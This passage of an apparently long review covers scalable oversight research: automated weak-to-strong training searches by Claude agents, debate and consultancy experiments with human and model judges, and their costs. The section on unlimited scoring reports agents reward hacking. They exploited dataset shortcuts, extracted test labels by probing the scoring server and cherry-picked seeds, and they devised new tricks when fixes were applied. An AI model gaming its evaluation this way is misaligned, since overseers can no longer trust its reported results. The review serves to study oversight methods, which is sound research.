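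2. A small statistical model estimates how often the supervisor errs on questions of each kind. It takes into account the supervisor's confidence, the student's margins and whether the two models agree. This step uses no correct labels. The estimates are simply the ones that make the observed weak labels most probable.
3. Bayes' rule combines the student's opinion with the weak label to give a probability that A is better.
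4. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the weak labels.
5. The trained student's predictions feed into new estimates of the supervisor's error rates and new probabilities. The method goes through this cycle of training and re-estimation twice.

Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. The statistical model estimates that, on questions like this one, the supervisor picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then:

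(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The student therefore trains towards A, against the weak label. If its initial probability for A had been only 52%, the same calculation would give 0.38 and the student would train towards the weak label. OpenAI's confidence loss also mixes the student's prediction into the target, but with the same weight for every question at a given point in training, whereas here the weight depends on how reliable the supervisor seems on each question.

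A supervisor without correct labels could run this method but not repeat the search that produced it, because the server calculated each PGR from correct labels.

### From new questions to Claude Sonnet 4

The PGR of 0.97 was measured on test questions that the student had not trained on, including those from the two separate benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents could submit predictions without limit and saw the PGR each time, so they could choose methods that happened to do well on those questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

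In a stricter test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove parts of a method. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, where the student's untrained judgements, which it relied on heavily, were much less accurate. The best method therefore did not depend on a quirk of the chat data, although its advantage was much smaller on one of the two new tasks. Both models were the same as before, so the test does not show whether the methods work on larger ones.

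Wen and colleagues tried posterior label modelling on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful answers. Their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but it reached 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97.

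Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of the method, in which the model chooses between two answers. Its margins were too small to correct many labels. As the worked example above shows, when the model starts near 50%, the probabilities follow the weak labels and the method differs little from plain training.

The researchers suspect that they failed to bring out preferences the model actually had. They asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each answer. Their explanation is plausible because Sonnet 4 is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter model, but they did not test it. The production data may also have contained more pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, in which case a better prompt would help less.

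One trial can't separate these explanations because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. A result within the noise also does not rule out a small improvement, and the Sonnet 4 trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says that the effect vanished in production, which is fair for this method in this trial but not for the agents' methods in general. The trial does show that a high PGR on a pair of small models was not enough to predict a gain on a large one, even when the same team ran both experiments.

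The method used on coding failed for a similar reason, as it also relied on judgements the student made before training, which were too poor to use. In both cases the researchers could have first checked these judgements on a small sample with correct labels. This check needs only inference, so it takes far less compute than a training run. Poor results would be a good reason to try another method or ask the question differently, although good results would not guarantee that training succeeds.

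### What unlimited scoring allowed

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without improving weak-to-strong training, which is reward hacking. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these methods.

Some agents exploited patterns in the datasets. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor and choose that answer. In the coding data, the programs came from several language models. One agent found a way to group the programs by the model that wrote them and identified which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which showed directly whether they were correct. None of these methods requires a weak supervisor or any knowledge in the student, so the resulting PGR doesn't measure weak-to-strong generalization.

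The second set of test questions did not reveal the dataset shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, where they had found fewer shortcuts, and kept maths and coding for testing methods afterwards.

Other tricks used the scoring server. An agent could find the correct label for a test question by submitting each possible answer in turn, with its other predictions unchanged, and seeing which gave the higher PGR. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

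Choosing the best seed inflates a score even if nobody intends to cheat. If a method's PGR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 seeds will score about 0.13 above the method's average. Luck on that scale could easily change the order of methods with similar scores, such as those at 0.75 and 0.78 in the table, but it can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The result of 0.94 on maths is further evidence that the best method works.

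Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used tricks, but Wen and colleagues also found that agents responded to fixes with new tricks.

Short training runs on small models make it practical to try hundreds of ideas, but every additional attempt scored on the same questions makes it more likely that the winner fits those questions by chance or by a trick. The risk is lower for a person who tries ten ideas in a week. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the winners on new ones. People also have to decide how far the results apply outside the experiment, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl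 and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judgement on questions like this is systematically unreliable.

### A later search with more tests

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues got better transfer on a different problem. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although 4.7 times 3 billion parameters is only about 14 billion.

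The scoring was also harder to exploit, because agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the benchmark used to test the final methods. When Chen and colleagues instead scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

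Chen and colleagues also ran searches directly on larger models, which avoids having to transfer a method from a small one. In one search, twelve agents with eight H100 GPUs each worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $25,000 at the rental rate used earlier, excluding Claude's tokens. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In all these searches, the agents worked towards benchmarks or automated audits that could already detect the failure, so the searches did not test whether a strong model can learn from a supervisor that gets the answers wrong.

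## Debates judged by people

A debate experiment with human judges produces one right-or-wrong verdict each time a person finishes reading, whereas an automated search like Anthropic's gets a new score whenever a training run ends. The experimenters also have to find, train and pay the judges. The main experiments of this kind from 2022 to 2024 all used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Samuel Bowman, whose group at New York University (NYU) built QuALITY, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that a story takes 20 to 45 minutes to read. The experimenters cut the four options for each question to two, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

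### Written arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for the wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three quotes from the story. The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds, and this time limit made them weak judges.

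On about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that hurried readers had chosen and careful readers had found the most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes as well, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments, so adding the arguments didn't help. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

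Writers earned $18 per story plus bonuses averaging $7.43 for about 14 arguments, or $1.79 per argument. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they answered correctly, or about 43 cents per question at 70% accuracy. The two arguments for a question therefore cost about $3.60, eight times as much as one judgment, although several judges could read the same pair.

Neither writer had replied to the other, which might explain the failure. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid ten writers about $20 an hour to add counter-arguments. They also tested 32 judges and kept the best 16. These judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with quotes alone and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, not a statistically significant difference. When the scoring rewarded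 judges more strongly for abstaining if unsure, they gave wrong answers 13 to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

### Hiring the debate team

The same NYU group then changed the design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and they could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked. Michael and colleagues thought these changes explained why their results differed from the earlier ones. A debater who may always face another round has more reason not to lie, and a judge who can't skim the story has to rely on the debate.

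The researchers used human debaters because, as Bowman explained, language models were not yet reliable enough at answering questions about long stories to make the debates interesting. The human debaters also stood in for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of the time. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student with experience of legal argument. They served as both debaters and judges.

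Judges reported a probability for each answer, and their score depended on the probability they gave the correct one at the end:

score = log₂(probability of the correct answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who ended at 90% on the correct answer after two extra rounds would score −0.25, while one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story. Participants were paid hourly regardless of score, but they saw their rankings, learned the correct answer after each session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

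Over 413 sessions, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the evidence that would have settled the question. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

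Estimating the cost of these sessions takes some guesswork. Bowman recalled that the students came in for several hours a week over several months. If the 13 hired participants worked four hours a week for four months at $20 an hour, they worked about 900 hours in total. Each session would then have taken a little over two hours of paid time, or $44, including the debaters, the judge and the feedback meetings. The true cost could easily be half or double that. The estimate also excludes the researchers' own time, and the project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

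### GPT-4-Turbo takes over the arguing

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and consultant in their main test. They made it more persuasive with best-of-16 sampling. The model drafts 16 versions of each speech, and another copy, which can't see the story, picks the one most likely to convince a judge. This method needs no training or correct labels.

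The judges needed much more preparation than the debaters. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour through the annotation platform Pareto. In the first week, each person judged 24 easier questions and saw the correct answers afterwards. In the second, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers kept 21 people based on their agreement with the other judges and the quality of their written explanations. They deliberately did not select on accuracy, because nobody could do that for questions whose answers are unknown. The 21 then spent an hour or two practicing giving well-calibrated probabilities, which means that answers they are 80% confident in should be right 80% of the time.

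After five weeks of trying out prompts and models on these judges, the final test took another four weeks and covered 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also gave debates and consultancies to GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| What the judge sees | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. They also had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round to be generated, which adds roughly $0.60 to $1.20 to a judge's pay over the two extra rounds.

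When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgments on the same question and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

### What one judgment cost

Khan and colleagues report 6,476 judgments and more than a thousand hours of judging, or about nine minutes per judgment. At $35 an hour, each judgment cost about $5.40. This estimate is a minimum because it excludes any platform fees and treats "more than a thousand" hours as exactly a thousand. A judgment cost about 12 times as much as in the first study by Parrish and colleagues because it took six times as long and the judges earned twice as much per hour.

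Only 953 of the judgments, or 15%, came from the final test. The others came from work that included training, selecting judges, trying out prompts, and measuring how people did without arguments. Divided among the final test's judgments alone, the total bill of at least $35,000 comes to about $37 each.

Every judge read a new transcript, even for a question someone else had already judged, so generating the arguments adds to the cost of each judgment. Khan and colleagues needed 16 drafts per speech and generated three candidates for each, because many came out too long or too short. A debate with six speeches therefore took 288 drafts and 96 ratings. Suppose a draft is 400 tokens long, a rating takes 1,500 tokens, and the story, instructions and earlier speeches take 8,500. With a 70-billion-parameter debater on rented GPUs, one debate would cost about 5 cents if the software processed the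 story once per speech, and about 40 cents if it processed the story again for every draft.

GPT-4-Turbo may be much larger. If it has the 2 trillion parameters that EleutherAI assumed for GPT-4, the same debate would cost between $1.30 and $12. These estimates also assume that the hardware runs as fast as in training, but it usually runs slower when generating text.

| Study | Who argued | Estimated cost of the arguments | Estimated cost of one judgment |
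|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | $3.60 per question | $0.43 |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate students and researchers | $44 per session, including the judge | Included in the $44 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | $0.05 to $0.40 with a 70-billion-parameter model; $1.30 to $12 with 2 trillion | $5.40 |

Once models could argue well, experimenters no longer had to pay two people to read a story and write speeches about it. When a mid-sized model writes the speeches, the judge's pay is nearly all of a debate's cost. A very large model that drafts 16 versions of every speech can still cost as much as the judge, but experimenters can reduce that cost by drafting fewer versions or storing the processed story. The judge's pay is harder to reduce because the judge still has to read the debate.

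### Why GPT-4 helped in one study and not the other

In Michael and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it poorly on how well it answered its opponent's arguments.

GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges when it acted as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Some judges learned to ask it about the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was arguing for the wrong one. Its weakness at deception made consultancy unusually hard for debate to beat.

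Khan and colleagues told debaters to list possible quotes before writing, attack the opponent in the second round and defend themselves in the third. They also rewrote the prompts repeatedly to stop models from conceding when they had the wrong answer. They evaluated each change by the debater's win rate rather than the judge's accuracy, because a debater that concedes whenever it is wrong makes the judge look accurate without helping anyone who lacks the correct answer.

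In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token limit as in the NYU study and only one draft per speech, and debate still beat consultancy. The stronger model and the 16 drafts therefore can't be the whole explanation. The prompts, the fixed three rounds and the selection of judges may all have contributed.

Chance may also have contributed to the difference between the two studies' results. Michael and colleagues had only 87 GPT-4 debates and 76 GPT-4 consultancies, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. The 10-point advantage for debate that Khan and colleagues found is at the edge of that range, so the two results do not clearly conflict.

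The claim that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts rests mainly on experiments with model judges. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of sampling and revision, and rated them by their wins, as in chess. They then had copies of the same debater argue against each other, and the judges' verdicts were more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

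The check with people was much smaller. Consistent with the trend, people judged less accurately with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with the GPT-4 models in any of the other experiments. But their accuracy was about the same with both weaker debaters, although model judges had rated the two far apart, at 79 and −60. The best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them.

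### Where model judges differed from people

The three conditions ranked in the same order with human and model judges, but the gaps between them differed in size. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 with GPT-4-Turbo, so using only the model judge would have more than doubled the measured advantage. The model did especially badly in consultancy. Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time.

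People were also better calibrated than GPT-4-Turbo. In debates they were somewhat underconfident, whereas the model was consistently overconfident. Its verdict sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and in a quarter of those cases it was more than 98% confident both times. Researchers can correct for order by judging every transcript twice, which adds little expense when the judge is a model. Averages over different groups of judges don't show whether people and models err on the same debates. A 2026 study with 507 people later compared people and models within one experiment.

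Model judges did, however, reproduce one finding of Parrish and colleagues. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was much more accurate when it saw only the quotes than when it also saw the arguments, because free text gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. Most of the human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mainly on quotes. Much of the benefit of these debates may therefore come from having two opponents search a hidden text for evidence. That benefit would not carry over to tasks where nothing is hidden, and Khan and colleagues found no improvement in early trials of such tasks, with GPT-4 as the debater and Claude 2 as the judge.

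### How far the samples go

The 10-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found for human debate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 21 points. That calculation treats the sessions as independent, but the same few people judged many of them, often on the same stories. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the mix of participants differed between conditions. The advantage was still just significant when they allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487).

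The larger study has many more judgments, but they cover only 47 questions. Several people judged each question in every condition, and a question that is unusually easy to argue about affects all of their verdicts on it. Khan and colleagues could not easily add questions because they could use each story only once. After filtering for difficulty and clarity, they had only 200 usable questions for all of their human experiments.

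At $5.40 per judgment, small effects are much more expensive to detect than large ones. An experimenter needs about 430 independent judgments, costing around $2,300, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 88% and 78% accuracy. Detecting a difference between 88% and 85% with the same probability takes about 4,100 judgments and $22,000. Repeated judgments of the same question provide less information than judgments of different questions, so the real numbers would be higher.

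### Judges who already trust the model

In consultancy, the judge knows that the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. Someone supervising a real AI system usually knows that it is right more often than not, and may know the system's answer in advance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this knowledge affects people's judgment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

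In an initial pilot, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering four questions each. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it scored 69%, and people who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%. Neither group did better than the model alone, and the second group's score did not differ significantly from the model's.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were correct for 75% of the questions, and knew that these were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

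Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. People who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have done at least as well. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. When they found no evidence against the answer, many treated that as support for it. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

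All this took about 1,700 hours of research, more than the minimum that Khan and colleagues report for their whole study. At an assumed $20 an hour, it would have cost $34,000, or $6.70 per answer. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect an improvement of about four correct answers in 48, so the study could still easily have missed a smaller one. The suggestions appeared to reduce accuracy among the first 67 participants but not among the other 39. The experiments also did not test debates with several rounds, so they provide little evidence about whether confirmation bias would undermine such debates.

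Earlier studies compared debate with consultancy, but that comparison alone does not show whether debate improves on the model's own answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than consulting a frontier model that was free to choose which answer to argue for. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, compared with 88% for people judging its debates. Trusting the model would have given better answers than judging the debates as long as the model was honest, but debate is meant for cases where a supervisor can't assume that.

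Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and others in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that didn't. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. This strategy raises accuracy only while people know things the model doesn't, and the extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), points out that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

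## Human and model judges compared in one study

Researchers often replace human judges with weaker models to save time and money, but this works only if debate affects both kinds of judge in roughly the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same set of claims. They found that debate helped people and mostly failed to help models, though much of that difference may come from the design of the experiment.

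### One hundred claims and a prior belief

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 claims on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words. No text was hidden from the judge, so the debaters' advantage came from their general ability and knowledge. The researchers prepared each debate in two versions, with the order of the arguments swapped. They collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models, and trained none of the models.

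Each topic has a true and a false general belief, and each claim has a true version that fits the true belief and a false version that fits the false one. For supersonic aircraft, the false belief is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. In one claim about American policy in the 1970s, the true version is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false version is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who holds the false belief will tend to choose the false version.

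Participants first picked one of the two general beliefs, then one version of the claim, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading one debate, they chose again. About half started with the true general belief. Where one group was too large, a script removed some of its responses at random.

Models couldn't be balanced this way because they usually held the true belief already. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed half of the model judges to hold the false belief and half to hold the true one. They also ran the models with no assigned belief.

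### How much people gained

In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Of these 80, 18 switched to the wrong answer and 16 to the right one, but average confidence still rose from 57 to 73.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because the debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. Two other groups read debates and gave verdicts before discussing them, and they gained only 11 and 4 points. When all 324 people are pooled, accuracy rises from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 16.

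Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a different claim on the same topic. After the debate, 58.4% of people chose correctly on the new claim, which was not significantly better than guessing.

### Models that already knew most of the answers

The table shows the proprietary models with no assigned belief. The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
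|---|---|---|---|
| People (three groups pooled) | 48.5% → 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

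Among the models, only the change for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant (p = .044). The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 has a p-value of .068.

The last two columns give a fairer comparison than the change in accuracy, because a judge who starts at 85% has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. If the human judges had started at 85.26%, like Claude Sonnet 4, and had changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%. At those rates, debate raises accuracy only for judges who start below about 69%.

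This calculation means that a rise for people and a fall for Claude Sonnet 4 are not, by themselves, evidence that the two judge arguments differently. It is not a forecast, because many of the people's right answers were guesses, and people who really knew 85% of the answers would probably give up fewer of them. The models also differ from one another as much as they differ from people. GPT-5.2 almost never abandoned a right answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so about one time in ten.

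The wording of the instructions may have contributed. The prompt for the final verdict instructs the judge to rely on its earlier answer and the arguments, not on general knowledge. If the models with no assigned belief received the same prompt, some may have set aside their general knowledge.

Even after its accuracy declined, Claude Sonnet 4 was 20 percentage points more accurate than the human judges. The models are the better judges for a developer who only wants correct verdicts on these claims. But their accuracy comes mostly from knowledge they gained in training, and debate is meant for questions on which the judge lacks such knowledge.

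Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model that Carro and colleagues tested with consultancy. Its accuracy fell with consultancy too, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so they found no advantage for debate over consultancy with this judge.

### Beliefs held on instruction

Assigning false beliefs lowered the models' starting accuracy but made the results harder to interpret. The instructions told a judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also allowed it to change its position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting. If a model keeps the false belief, the arguments may have failed to persuade it, or it may be following the instruction to stay in role.

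Results varied widely among model judges with a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. People who held the false belief improved from 20% to 44% in the main debate condition. They had chosen the belief themselves and had not been asked to defend it, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people are more open to correction than models.

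The same problem affects confidence. High confidence after a debate was a useful signal among people, whose verdicts were correct 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, compared with 61% overall. In panels of models, judges with an assigned false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, as one would expect from models following their instructions.

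### A preference for the first argument

The three small open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, showed a clearer weakness. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall was significant.

The order of the arguments explains most of the decline. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second, and Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Both models therefore chose the first argument about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

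This is a fault in the judges, and an experimenter who shows every debate in only one order could easily mistake it for an effect of debate. The judge may also need a minimum level of ability for debate to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was above a capability threshold.

### Three votes instead of one

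After collecting the verdicts, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the best human result in the study, but the difference was only two groups.

Simple probability predicts a result close to this. If each judge is right with probability p and the three err independently, the majority is right with probability:

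3p² − 2p³

If each judge is right with probability 0.586, the pooled figure for people after a debate, a majority vote of three independent judges is right with probability 0.63. Voting adds about 4 to 7 points but requires three times as many judges. It helps more when individuals are more accurate, as they were in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, and it lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. In groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the majority vote was right only 41.7% of the time.

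Discussion was less useful than voting. When groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose.

Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8% accuracy, and voting among seven copies reached 56.3%. These figures are very weak evidence about voting by models, because half of the panels had a majority of judges with an assigned false belief. Three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time when most of their judges had a true belief and 12.1% of the time otherwise, so the design nearly guaranteed an average close to 50%. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among different models, but they found that discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models, with different personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

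### The same comparison with sources to cite

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used both human and model judges to assess 121 claims about COVID-19. The human judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite web sources that the judges could not open.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage may be partly due to the choice of judges. All the consultancy sessions came first, and Rahman and colleagues then kept 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, selecting those who had engaged most thoughtfully.

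With debate, GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy as a judge and Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%, almost the same as the human judges. Qwen was 19 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, although the same small model's accuracy fell in the later study. The two studies used different claims and debaters. Debate also played a different role in this study, because it gave the judge evidence it did not have. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most in such cases, and less when a judge has to revise an existing belief.

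Rahman and colleagues compared individual verdicts as well as averages by giving a model judge each claim that a person had judged. In debates, the two verdicts agreed 67.9% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies whose errors were unrelated would agree 58% of the time, so the observed agreement was only about a quarter of the way from that level to 100%. Rahman and colleagues do not report how often two people agree with each other, so it is hard to know how bad this is.

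Rahman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o more like a person by giving it the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other details of real participants. These persona judges reached 78.5% accuracy, which the researchers present as promising for oversight. But the judges were poor imitations of the participants. They were 8 points more accurate than the people they were supposed to represent, and in debates they agreed with those people slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona.

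### What the verdicts cost

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across the five experiments. They do not state how long the tasks took, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) allowed 15 minutes for a debate with the same number of speeches, six. If each task took 15 minutes and paid the average of the five rates, the 690 people would have earned about £2,600 in total. The recruitment platform, Prolific, added a fee of one third in the study by Rahman and colleagues. With the same fee, each usable verdict would have cost about £6.90, or more if the group discussions took longer.

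Finding people with particular beliefs raises the cost. Rahman and colleagues spent $1,973 surveying 650 people to find their 68 judges, or $29 per judge. The judges' sessions took 11 minutes on average. If the sessions paid the same rate as the survey, about $16 an hour, each of the 896 sessions cost about $6, including the survey and fees.

Carro and colleagues don't report what the model judges cost to run. With a 70-billion-parameter judge and 2,000 tokens per verdict, 75,000 verdicts would take about 15 GPU-hours, or $23 at the rental rate used earlier. Even if generating text raised the cost tenfold, all 75,000 would cost less than paying people for 40 verdicts.

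### Where a model can take a person's place

The low price makes models useful for preparing an experiment with people. Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as needless jargon or extra length, could sway the judges of debates about detective stories. They rewrote each manipulated debate until at least one of six models moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. The 369 people who then judged the debates also moved towards that side, by 8.6 points on average. The models therefore helped find debates that mislead people, but Liu and colleagues did not show people the debates that failed the screening, so it is unknown how much the models improved the selection.

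*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared model and human scores for debate speeches and found that some models agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. However, the scores measured the quality of each speech, and a good speech can defend a false claim.

If a developer plans to use a model as the judge in training, that model is the right judge to test, because it isn't standing in for a person. Its results still don't show how much debate would help people. In both studies that used human and model judges, the model verdicts were a poor guide to how much debate helped people or which claims people would get wrong. To answer those questions, experimenters need people to judge at least a random sample of the debates. Ideally, several people would judge each debate, so that experimenters can compare how often the model agrees with people to how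 often people agree with each other.

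## Debates judged by weaker models, without training

Inference-only experiments with model judges cost so little that researchers can test debate on many kinds of question and with judges of several strengths.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five hid nothing and covered subjects such as maths, logic and graduate-level science. The last used questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. Repeating the 1,152 questions with different protocols, judges and settings took about 5 million model calls, including every draft, speech and verdict. This was more than 4,000 calls per question.

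Debate beat consultancy on all types of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
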